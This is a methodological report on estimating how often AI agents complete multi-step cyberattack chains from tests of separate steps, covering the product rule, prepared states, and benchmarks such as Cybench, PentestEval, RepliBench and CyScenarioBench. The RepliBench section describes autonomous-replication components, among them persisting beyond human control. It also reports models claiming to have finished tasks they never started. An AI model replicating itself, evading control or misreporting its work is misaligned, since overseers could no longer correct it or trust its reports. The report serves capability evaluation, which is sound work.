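# Estimating an AI agent's success on a full attack chain from tests of its separate steps

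## Attack chains, checkpoints and the problem of rare success

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model reads its instructions, proposes an action such as running a command or a short program, receives the output, and uses it to choose the next action, repeating this until it finishes or runs out of budget. Evaluators usually count the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Because agents can write code and operate computers, governments and AI companies test whether they could carry out cyberattacks, and how much of an attack they could complete without a human.

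An attack on an organisation's network normally takes many steps. The attackers survey the network, gain a foothold on one machine, move from there to others, and eventually reach the data or control they want. A sequence like this, in which each step depends on earlier ones, is called an attack chain. An agent achieves end-to-end success when it completes the whole chain from the beginning without help.

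Many early tests of AI agents were capture-the-flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions in which the player has to find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server. A program can grade such a test by comparing strings. In a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was moving from these challenges to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent attempts a multi-step attack. He said the challenges usually put a handful of machines on a flat network, where every machine is visible to the others. They also leave out most of the dull work of finding one's way around the network, which is where he expected to see real bottlenecks. In the ranges he described, the agent has to explore, backtrack, and use what it finds in one part of the network in another part.

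One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, across four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 post, that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The attacker already has some access to the network when the chain begins, so "end to end" means from the starting point the designers chose. Adding the initial break-in would lengthen the chain, and the agent's chance of completing it could only stay the same or fall.

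### Checkpoints and prepared states

Grading a 32-step chain as pass or fail discards most of the information from a run. An agent that completes 30 steps gets the same mark as one that never leaves the first machine. Ghanem addressed this by breaking the task into predetermined checkpoints and scoring how far the agent gets. A checkpoint is a point in the chain at which an evaluator can record progress or begin a test.

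Checkpoints are more commonly used to record progress. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gives agents partial credit on capture-the-flag challenges by labelling the logs of their runs. It found that many agents make measurable progress on the early reconnaissance and then fail at later stages, a pattern that a pass-or-fail score would have hidden.

The other use takes more preparation. The evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state, which is an environment set up as if the agent had already completed every step before the checkpoint and gained the access and information those steps would have yielded. Evaluators can build this state by following a golden solution, which is a human-written solution of the earlier steps. They then run the agent from the prepared state several times. The step success rate is the share of runs that complete the next step.

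### Why evaluators test the steps separately

The obvious way to estimate end-to-end success is to run the whole chain repeatedly and count the successes, but the number of runs needed grows quickly as success becomes rarer. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* runs on average. For an agent that completes a chain once in 400 tries, that average is 400 runs, and the chance of seeing no success in 400 runs is still about 37%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator needs roughly 1,200 runs.

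Each of those runs takes money and time. According to AISI, one run on a range with a limit of 100 million tokens costs about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that price, 400 runs cost $34,000, and an agent with a success rate of one in 10,000 would need $850,000 of runs for one expected success. Harder ranges take longer. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve AISI's hardest range. Four hundred runs of that length would take almost two years one after another. Running them in parallel would take less time but cost the same.

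In practice evaluators make far fewer attempts. For The Last Ones, AISI typically gave each model five or ten runs at the full token limit. Ten failures in ten runs are weak evidence of inability, because an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten runs in about 6% of tests. Low success rates matter because an attacker can make many more than ten attempts. If each attempt has a one in 400 chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have about a 92% chance of producing at least one success. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that capabilities are especially hard to assess when agents display them only rarely.

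Full runs also produce plenty of evidence about the early steps but hardly any about the late ones, a weakness that more money only partly fixes. In a chain of two steps, each with a one-in-20 chance of success, the agent completes both about once in 400 runs. Of 100 full runs, about 95 end at the first step and only five reach the second. If the evaluator instead makes 100 attempts at each step separately, both steps are tested equally, and the total cost need not be much higher because each attempt covers only part of the chain. Assuming for now that the two rates can simply be multiplied, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is about 0.16 percentage points, against 0.50 for the 100 full runs. The true success rate for the whole chain is only 0.25%. Højmark and colleagues found that testing by steps does reduce variance but also introduces bias, so the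 estimates scatter less, but around a value that may be wrong.

AISI ran into the problem of unreached steps in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so the failure gave little evidence of how well it could attack the industrial systems. A newer version of the same model completed the range in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month. A test from a prepared state at the start of the industrial part could have supplied some of the missing evidence earlier.

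It can be hard to tell why an agent stops at a particular step. GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell from records of such runs whether a model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going. Starting a fresh run at the step where the agent stalled would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent then completes the step easily, it probably had the necessary skill.

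### The product rule

To get from separate steps back to the whole chain, evaluators rely on an elementary rule of probability. For a chain of *k* steps in a fixed order,

P(all *k* steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step *k* | steps 1 to *k* − 1),

where the vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of completing a step in those runs where the agent has completed all the steps before it.

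The rule follows from counting runs. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 full runs of a three-step chain. It completes the first step in 400 runs, the second in 100 of those 400, and the third in 25 of those 100. Multiplying the shares gives 400/1,000 × 100/400 × 25/100. The 400s and 100s cancel, leaving 25/1,000, the share of runs that completed every step. The rule holds as long as the order is fixed and completing the chain means completing every step in turn. The steps do not have to be independent or equally hard, and the agent does not have to behave consistently.

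It also explains why end-to-end success can be so rare when no single step is very hard. An agent that has a 95% chance of passing each of 32 steps, once it has completed the earlier ones, completes the whole chain 19% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the chain 3% of the time, and at about 83%, once in 400 runs. Ten full runs by this last agent would have a 97.5% chance of showing no success, whereas ten attempts at any one step would usually produce about eight successes. Success rates of that size are easy to measure, which is much of the reason for testing steps separately.

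The factors in the product rule differ from the step success rates that evaluators measure. In the product rule, "given steps 1 and 2" refers to runs in which the agent completed steps 1 and 2 itself. By then it has used part of its budget, its working memory holds a long record of what it tried, and it may have left mistakes behind in the network. A test from a prepared state includes none of this history unless the evaluator adds it. The milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates end-to-end success by multiplying the measured rates as though they were the factors in the product rule. That may be reasonable, but it does not follow from the product rule alone. It requires assumptions about the agent and the task, which can be put as three questions.

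### What the multiplication assumes

A prepared state may differ from one the agent would reach by itself, and the difference could push the estimate either way. The prepared state may be tidier than anything the agent would have produced, which makes the next step look easier than it is. It may also be unfamiliar, because the agent did not do the earlier work and has to discover what it has been given, which makes the step look harder. The transport assumption is that success measured from prepared states carries over to states the agent reaches by itself. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version because they want an upper limit on risk. They assume only that, whatever happened earlier in the chain, the agent is no more likely to pass a step in deployment than in the test. They state explicitly that the test does not check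 this assumption, and it could hardly do so, since every run begins from a state that somebody else prepared.

An agent might do the steps in another order, skip one, or reach the goal in a way the designers never considered. Its total chance of success is the chance of succeeding by the listed route plus the chance of succeeding by any other. If the listed route works in 2% of runs and an unlisted shortcut works in another 3%, the true figure is 5%, but even a perfect measurement of every listed step would give 2%. Leaving out other routes always makes the estimate too low. This is a practical problem for the newest tests. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a range called Zero Energy, whose designers deliberately planted no route to compromise. Such a network has no official list of steps, so an evaluator who wanted checkpoints would have to take them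 from a route that a person or a model had found.

Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can underestimate an agent's success on the full chain when failures at different steps go together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a two-step chain in which something settled at the start of each run determines whether the agent passes both steps, with probability *r*, or fails both. Tested separately from fresh starts, each step has a success rate of *r*, so the product is *r*², but the agent completes the chain with probability *r*. If *r* is 10%, multiplying gives 1%, a tenth of the true rate. The product rule still holds if the second factor is the chance of passing step 2 given that the agent passed step 1, which here is 100%. The separate test of step 2 measured 10% because it mixed runs in which the agent would pass both steps with runs in which it would fail both.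 This pattern could arise in practice if, for instance, a model refuses the task from the outset in some runs and cooperates throughout in the others.

This last question overlaps with the one about prepared states, since a hidden cause that has been acting since the start of a run is part of the history that a prepared state leaves out. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues list shared causes among the ways the transport assumption can fail. The question still seems worth asking separately, because an evaluator could reproduce every file, account and setting that the agent would have left behind and still miss the cause, which lies in the agent's behaviour and not in the network.

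### Where the inference still matters

For the strongest models, estimating success from separate steps is now often unnecessary, because evaluators can count how often the models complete the full chain. As of late 2026, these models complete many simulated ranges outright. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards against misuse switched off, solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run.

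Below that level, counting successes still fails. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and the weaker open models stall partway through easier ranges. The leading models have the same problem on harder targets. Irregular, a security-testing firm, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on 39% of the challenges it classes as Hard, which involve real software and hardware, and on none in the Elite class above them.

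The inference matters most for claims that an AI system lacks a capability. In November 2024 AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments, for use in a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. A handful of failed full runs is too little evidence for such a claim, and failures at separate steps might strengthen it. But an unlisted route or a shared cause of failure can make the estimate too low, which is the dangerous kind of error here.

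## How evaluations divide a chain and choose where the agent starts

Whether failures at separate steps can support a claim of inability depends on what the evaluator measured at each step. Published evaluations divide long tasks in four main ways. Some score an agent's progress within one run from the beginning, some lead it through the task with a series of questions, some start it afresh from prepared states, and some test component skills without later combining them. Each design yields a percentage or a score for each model, but these numbers measure different things, and most of them should not be used in the product rule.

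### Progress within a single run

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* introduced DeepRed, a benchmark of ten capture-the-flag challenges, each on its own virtual machine. The agent starts every challenge from the beginning, knowing the target's address and the format of the flag. It can take up to 60 actions, using a terminal and web search, and gets no help along the way.

The checkpoints come from public write-ups, in which players explain how they solved a challenge. The researchers turned each write-up into a list of yes-or-no checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering credentials or gaining a first foothold. Each checkpoint describes an outcome, so the agent gets credit whichever tool it used. Each of the ten challenges has a single solution path, and its checkpoints follow that path in order.

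Someone then has to decide from the log of a run which checkpoints the agent completed. Human raters often needed several hours per log at first, and just under an hour once they knew the challenges. To save this time, the researchers had one language model summarise the log and another compare the summary with the list of checkpoints. They checked the method on 60 logs, each labelled independently by two people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 between people and 0.72 between people and the best of twelve pairs of models. The second figure may be slightly too high because thebest pair was chosen after comparing the results. Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the summaries. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote them, kappa was below zero whichever model did the judging, probably because the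 summaries left out the technical evidence.

Ten models attempted each challenge three times. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. MiniMax-M1 completed 22%, Devstral 2512 21%, MiMo-V2 Flash and Palmyra X5 20% each, Gemini 2.0 Flash 16%, Nova-2 Lite 13%, Grok Code Fast 1 and Qwen3-Next 12% each, and Nemotron-3 Nano 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag of any challenge. The researchers excluded models that cost more than $10 per million output tokens, so these scores do not measure the strongest systems.

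An average like 35% does not determine how often the agent finishes. The agent could complete everything in 35% of its runs and nothing in the rest, or it could always get about a third of the way and never finish. For example, AISI reports that on The Last Ones, the 32-step range, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the other seven averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. The newer model's failed runs therefore ended only about two steps later, on average, than the older model's runs, even though the newer model finished 30% of its attempts and the older one finished none.

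The evaluator can use the full record of the runs, which contains more than the average, to count the runs that reached each checkpoint and calculate the share of those that reached the next. These shares estimate the actual factors in the product rule, so the transport assumption is unnecessary. However, the evaluator can't calculate a share for a late step that no run reaches.

An agent may also miss a checkpoint for reasons other than lack of ability. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 of its 60 actions on average and MiniMax-M1 nearly all of them, so the agents might have reached some late checkpoints with more actions. The researchers' observations suggest that the limit was not the main problem, since most progress came in the first 20 actions, after which the agents tended to get lost, repeat failing commands or start over. If a write-up skips a stage or describes only one of several routes,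 an agent that takes another route also gets too little credit, but the researchers found no such case in the logs they read by hand.

### Guided subtasks in order

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent some help. It divides 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions into subtasks, each a question with a short answer. The answer to the last question in each task is always the flag. The agent gets a few actions and one answer per question, then moves on with its memory intact, whether or not the answer was right.

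The benchmark has three scores. Unguided performance is the share of tasks in which the agent captures the flag without seeing any of the questions. Subtask-guided performance is the share in which it captures the flag after working through the questions. Subtask performance is the average share of questions, including the last, that it answers correctly.

With a single attempt per task, guidance had mixed effects. Of eight models, four captured more flags with guidance, three captured fewer and one captured the same number. Llama 3.1 405B went from three tasks to six and GPT-4o from five to seven, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from seven to six. Changes of one or two tasks could easily be chance. When Zhang and colleagues gave the two strongest models three attempts per task and counted the best, guidance raised the score in six of eight combinations of model and agent design and never lowered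 it. In the most favourable combination, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 20% to 27.5%. The hardest task it solved with guidance in that combination had taken the fastest human team over two hours, compared with 11 minutes for the hardest task it solved unguided.

Different action limits may partly explain the mixed result. An unguided agent could use its 15 actions however it liked, whereas a guided agent had only five for each question, including the final one. An agent that needed a long uninterrupted attempt at the end would have been worse off with guidance.

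The questions that guide an agent through a task can reveal the answer to a step it failed. In one task with five questions, GPT-4o answered the first correctly but failed the second, which asked it to name the file containing a certain weakness. The third question named that file and asked about a detail of it. With this information, GPT-4o answered the remaining questions and captured the flag. It scored four out of five on the subtasks and a full pass on the guided task. Without the questions, failing to find the file might have ended the attempt.

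An agent can learn from a question that there is something to find, and what kind of thing it is, even if the question leaks no earlier answer. An experiment in *PentestEval* gives some idea of how much this information helps. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to rank a target's weaknesses by how useful each would be to attack next, and scored the rankings by agreement with experts, where 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.25. It rose to 0.31 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 0.50 when the prompt stated what the current step was meant to achieve. A test that starts an agent partway through a chain and states the next goal gives the same kind of help, even if the evaluator doesn't think of it as a hint.

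Success on the questions is therefore hard to convert into success on the chain. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of questions in the single-attempt tests, 46.8%, but captured only four of the 40 flags, with or without guidance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered a slightly smaller share and captured seven flags without guidance. These shares are also not step success rates, because a Cybench agent reaches question four regardless of how many of the first three it answered correctly, and it can use whatever the wording of the questions has revealed so far.

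AISI has used a less formal version of guidance, which Ghanem calls task-based probing. An expert watches the agent work and, between its actions, suggests things to try. Ghanem treats the result as qualitative evidence of how close the agent is to solving the task. That seems right, because the amount of help varies from run to run.

Cybench is now mainly of historical interest. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, frontier models went from single-digit success on it to practically 100% in about two years. NIST, the US standards institute, also found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. An agent that copies a flag from the web skips the whole chain, so its pass is no evidence about any of the steps. DeepRed uses public challenges too, but its designers filtered flags and known write-ups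 out of the search results.

### Fresh starts from prepared states

PentestEval is another published example of testing from prepared states. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Yang and colleagues divide it into six stages: information collection, weakness gathering, weakness filtering, attack decision-making, exploit generation and exploit revision. A fixed set of tools collects the information, so every model starts with the same profile of the target. For the later stages, three penetration testers independently worked through 12 simulated targets, and a panel of five experts checked and merged their solutions.

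When a model takes the test for one stage, it receives the experts' output from the previous stage. A model that would have gathered a poor list of weaknesses therefore still gets a good list to filter. The experts' output serves as the golden solution, although the model receives documents rather than a network where someone has already carried out the earlier steps.

Averaged over nine models, the scores were 0.29 for gathering, 0.55 for filtering, 0.25 for decision-making, 0.26 for exploit generation and 0.60 for revision. Multiplying them would be a mistake because only the last two are success rates. The gathering and filtering scores measure how much a model's list overlaps with the experts' list, and the decision-making score measures agreement with their ranking. For GPT-4o, the product of the four scores before revision is about 2%, yet a simple pipeline that used GPT-4o at every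 stage, and passed its own output from one stage to the next, succeeded in 31% of runs. The pipeline only had to find weaknesses that worked, not reproduce the experts' whole list.

How a model is set up as an agent also matters. Two autonomous agents that used the same GPT-4o model succeeded in 3% and 6% of runs on the same targets. The same set of stage scores is thus compatible with end-to-end rates that differ tenfold.

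Yang and colleagues then replaced parts of the pipeline's work with the experts' answers. With the correct list of weaknesses, average success rose from 31% to 50%. Adding the correct filtering raised it to 53%, and adding the correct attack decisions raised it to 67%. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because the results by target imply rates of at least 56%, 58% and 72% for the three assisted versions, but the versions rank in the same order either way. Based on the averages, the correct list of weaknesses made the largest single difference. However, each version kept the help given to the one before, so the experiment does not show how much correct decisions would have helped a pipeline still working from its own poor list.

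Each of these percentages is the chance of completing all the remaining steps in the chain from a prepared state, not just the next one. Measuring the remaining steps together avoids assumptions about how they combine. About a third of runs failed even with every earlier decision supplied, so this pipeline's exploit generation and revision were themselves unreliable. The 67% doesn't measure how often the pipeline would reach an equally good position on its own.

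An agent's in-run progress and its success from a prepared state can differ widely at the same step. Suppose an agent makes 100 full runs, reaches the fifth step in four of them and passes it in three, an in-run rate of 75%. When started from a prepared state at the fifth step, it passes in 30 of 100 attempts, or 30%. Both counts can be correct. The four runs that reached the fifth step may have been unusually good ones, in which the agent had already learned something that made the step easier. Or the higher rate may just be due to chance, since four runs are very few. An evaluator who puts the 30% into the product rule relies on the transport assumption.

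### Component tasks that nobody joins together

Some evaluations don't define a chain. AISI's *RepliBench* covers autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to create copies of itself that can spread across the internet. To decide what to test, AISI adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to study accidents. An engineer puts the accident at the top of the tree and works downwards, asking at each level what would have to happen for the event above to occur. AISI put successful replication at the top and asked which capabilities it would require.

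The first level has four parts: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), replicating onto new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persisting on those computers without coming back under human control. AISI divided each part further until it had pieces it could test. This produced 20 evaluations containing 86 tasks, although the same announcement elsewhere gives 65. The agent starts each evaluation in a separate environment and never has to use what it obtained in one evaluation to attempt another.

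AISI concludes that models probably cannot replicate autonomously if they cannot perform all the tasks, provided the tree correctly represents what replication requires. It adds that being able to perform every task does not mean a model could complete the whole process, and it does not estimate the probability of end-to-end success.

The tests covered seven models. The best model had a better than 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. This standard is generous, since an agent that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts meets it. The generosity makes sense when arguing that a model can't do something, because one success in ten attempts shows that it sometimes can. But the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would be far too high to use as a factor in the product rule, because a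 single run of the chain might allow only one attempt at each component.

The negative conclusion is also open to doubt, partly because it assumes that every component is necessary. All the models failed a test that required passing a bank-style identity check, which AISI considered a serious barrier to using the ordinary financial system without human help. A system with a human accomplice or another source of money might not need to pass one. The conclusion also assumes that failures reflect a lack of skill, and some did not. Models sometimes claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or left out parts that seemed ethically dubious. Each of these would count as a failure even if the model could have completed the component.

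### Scenarios with preconditions

Both a fixed list of checkpoints and a set of separate tasks leave out the choices an attacker makes between routes. Irregular designed *CyScenarioBench* to include these choices by building its scenarios around attack trees, which have the attacker's goal at the top and alternative ways of reaching it on branches below. Irregular derives its trees from real incidents and labels each point with the capabilities it requires and the conditions that must already hold in the environment. For example, moving to a second machine might require an account that works there. Evaluators can then use the tree to identify an attempt without such an account as an error, even if the same move would have been right later.

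Irregular runs its tests at three levels. A task tests one capability by itself, a path follows a single branch of the tree through several steps, and a campaign contains the whole attack with several possible routes. The evaluators record whether runs succeed and whether they fail through wrong turns, dead ends, losing track of earlier findings, or attempting moves whose preconditions do not hold. Irregular admits that its measures of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse. It keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training.

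The case for this design is that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate risk. But the failures it describes would make those tests overestimate what an agent can do, because the agent could pass every task separately and still be unable to combine them.

In Irregular's later results, two models differed much more on full scenarios than on separate tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. On separate tasks, Astra scored 100% against Sol's 94% in simulated network attacks, 100% against 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% against 51% in evading detection. Astra, the newer model, may be better at coordinating a long operation,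 but the product rule alone could produce a similar gap. An agent that passes each of ten steps 94% of the time completes all ten in 54% of runs, while one that never fails a step completes them every time. The separate tasks were not the steps of the scenarios, so the published figures don't show which explanation is right.

How much a 59% success rate means also depends on how hard the scenarios are. SOLVE+, which Irregular published as an early version for comment, scores the difficulty of a scenario before any AI system attempts it. The authors of a scenario divide it into steps and rate each step on five capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, operational security (staying undetected) and social engineering. The ratings refer to difficulty for people and normally run from 0 to 10. If the five ratings are *c*₁ to *c*₅, then

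step score = ln(exp(*c*₁) + … + exp(*c*₅) − 4),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the 4 is there so that a step with five ratings of zero scores zero. Because of the exponentials, the hardest capability dominates. A step rated 3.0 on exploit development and 1.9 on operational security scores 3.2, and two ratings of 3.0 give 3.7.

The same formula combines the *k* step scores, *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, into a score for the scenario. A sixth capability, planning and orchestration, gets a single rating *o* for the whole operation:

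scenario score = *o*/5 + ln(exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₖ) − (*k* − 1)).

Irregular applied this method to a ten-step scenario based on a known espionage group. The two hardest steps scored 3.4 and 3.0, and one of the easiest scored 0.8. Planning and orchestration had a rating of 4.2, which added 0.84 to the total. The total was 5.4, which is in the band Irregular considers suitable for an experienced security researcher.

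SOLVE+ treats difficulty as something like effort, which accumulates from step to step. Its formula does not include success rates, so a score of 5.4 does not give any agent's probability of completing the scenario. But when an agent stalls at a step, the profile shows whether that step was hard for people and which capability made it hard. Irregular provides a written description of each level and has a second person review the ratings, but they are still subjective.

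| Design | Starting state | Help given | Quantity measured | Main threat to inferring end-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress within one run | The beginning of the chain | None | Share of checkpoints the agent reaches by its own work | Few or no runs reach the late steps, and the average does not determine the completion rate |
| Guided subtasks in order | The beginning, with memory kept from question to question | Questions that reveal what to look for and sometimes an earlier answer | Share of questions answered, and flags captured with guidance | The questions repair failures that would end an unguided run |
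| Fresh starts from prepared states | A state or set of documents that experts prepared | Everything the earlier steps should have produced | Performance on the next step, or success on the rest of the chain | The agent's own earlier work might leave it in a different position |
| Separate component tasks | A new environment for each task | A stated goal for each task | Whether the agent shows each skill within a set number of attempts | Nothing tests the links between tasks, and the list may omit a route or include an unnecessary skill |
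| Full scenarios with preconditions | The beginning of the scenario | None | End-to-end success in that scenario, with difficulty scored separately | When every run fails, the success count cannot distinguish a rare ability from none |

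## Multiplying the success rates measured at each checkpoint

Phuong and colleagues designed the milestone method as a fallback for tasks that an agent never completes in full runs. They divide the task into steps, measure the agent's success rate on each step from a prepared state, and multiply the rates. If the agent completes the task in some full runs, they count those successes instead. Højmark and colleagues tested the method later in 2024, and their experiment is still the main evidence about its accuracy.

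### The procedure

The evaluator fixes the order of the steps, starts the agent from a prepared state at each checkpoint, records the step success rates and multiplies them:

P(whole task) ≈ P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × P(*M*ₖ | *M*ₖ₋₁),

where *M*ᵢ stands for having solved step *i*. An agent that passes three steps in 80%, 50% and 30% of attempts gets an estimate of 12%. Here "given *M*₁" refers to the prepared state, and the formula treats having solved a step as a single condition, although one solution may leave the agent much better placed than another.

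According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Phuong and colleagues ran the agent ten times at each step and estimated its success rate using a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the test, instead of multiplying the raw shares of successes. After *s* successes in *n* runs, the average of the updated distribution is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten failures in ten runs therefore count as a rate of 1/12, so a step that the agent never completed does not reduce the whole estimate to zero. Phuong and colleagues also calculated an upper limit for end-to-end success. If the prior and the method's other assumptions are right, there is a 97.5% probability that the true rate is below this limit.

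In a long chain, the prior can matter more than the data. Suppose an agent passes all ten of its runs at each of 32 steps. The product of the measured success rates is 100%, but with a uniform prior the estimated rate at each step is 11/12, and the product over 32 steps is about 6%. With 100 successful runs at each step, the estimate for the full chain would be 73%.

### How much the estimate scatters

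To measure how much testing each step separately reduces the scatter, the researchers simulated a chain of two steps, each with a success rate of 1/20, ten million times. With 100 attempts at each step, the product of the two measured success rates had a variance (the square of its standard error) 9.5 times lower than that of the success rate measured in 100 full runs.

Højmark and colleagues also give a general proof. If the true end-to-end rate is *p*, its estimate from *N* full runs has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. For *k* steps with rates *p*₁ to *p*ₖ and *N* attempts at each, the variance of the product is approximately

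*p*² × [(1 − *p*₁)/(*Np*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₖ)/(*Np*ₖ)].

Dividing both variances by *p*²/*N* leaves 1/*p* − 1 for the full runs and the sum of the terms 1/*p*ᵢ − 1 for the product. With two steps at 1/20, these are 399 and 19 + 19 = 38. The sum is never larger than 1/*p* − 1, because 1/*p* is the product of all the 1/*p*ᵢ and none of these is below 1. The formula gives a ratio of 10.5 here, compared with 9.5 in the simulation, because it omits some small terms, but the inequality still holds when they are included.

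Most of the reduction in error comes from the first few divisions of the chain. If an agent completes the full chain once in 400 runs on average, an estimate from 100 full runs has a typical error of about 200% of the true rate. With 100 attempts at each step, the typical error is about 65% for two equally hard steps, 30% for eight and 27% for sixteen. Each added checkpoint also gives the agent another chance to depart from the evaluator's list of steps, and the variance does not reflect that risk.

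### The same idea in engineering

Engineers use a similar decomposition to estimate how likely a building or bridge is to fail. Simulating the structure under random conditions and counting the failures takes too long. Zuev (2015) calculates in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* that if the structure fails in one case in 10,000, estimating that probability with a typical error of 10% takes a million simulations, each of which may be slow.

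Subset simulation, developed by Siu-Kui Au and James Beck, estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose a building counts as failed when its roof moves more than a certain distance. The algorithm might simulate 1,000 random cases, keep the 100 with the largest movement, and set a first threshold just below them, so that the chance of passing it is about 10%. It then generates new cases by making small random changes to those 100, accepting changes by a rule that keeps every case above the threshold and preserves the cases' relative probabilities. The top tenth of the new set determines the next threshold. If four such rounds reach the critical distance, the estimate is the product of four 10% chances, or one in 10,000. The share of cases to keep is adjustable, and *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives a range of 10% to 30%.

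Multilevel splitting applies the idea to processes that unfold over time, which makes it closer to an agent working through a chain. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a version with thresholds fixed in advance. Whenever a simulated run reaches the next threshold, the program saves the state needed to restart there, and the next batch of runs starts from the saved states. Multiplying the shares of runs that reach each successive threshold gives an estimate of the rare event's probability. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) cites a proof that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true probability.

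That result depends on starting each stage from states that earlier runs reached. Højmark and colleagues did something similar. They saved the text of each run that passed a step and the number of messages it had left, then started each attempt at the next step from one of these runs, picked at random. Phuong and colleagues instead used a golden solution, which the proof does not cover.

Even the resampling version differs from subset simulation, which generates new cases at every stage, because Højmark and colleagues only copied existing ones. Copies of the same run could diverge afterwards, since a language model's output is partly random, but they were identical up to the point of copying. If only a few runs pass a step, the results for all later steps depend on those few.

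The thresholds also differ from an evaluator's checkpoints in that every failure must pass all the lower thresholds. A roof cannot move 30 centimetres without first moving 20. An agent, however, may well reach its goal without passing a checkpoint that someone thought necessary, and better sampling does not solve this problem.

Højmark and colleagues recommend adapting other rare-event methods to agents. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses an adaptive form of splitting on language models, but that method moves its samples with gradients, which suit lists of numbers better than records of an agent's actions. No published work appears to apply these methods to attack chains.

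### A test on ten tasks

To test the milestone method, Højmark and colleagues built ten tasks in which each step depends on the previous step's result. They adapted four from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose AI assistants. In one task the agent had to debug a program and use its output in a calculation. In another it had to follow a trail of puzzles through a set of folders. None of the tasks was a cyberattack. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo attempted the other four, which gave a wide range of success rates.

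The researchers made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each step. A run that had not solved the task after 30 messages counted as a failure. In both conditions, the researchers prompted the agent to submit intermediate answers at set points so that a program could check each step.

They then graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer and the final answer correctly and in order. Under final-answer grading, only the last submission counted.

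| Task | Steps | Milestone estimate | Upper limit (97.5%) | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
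| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

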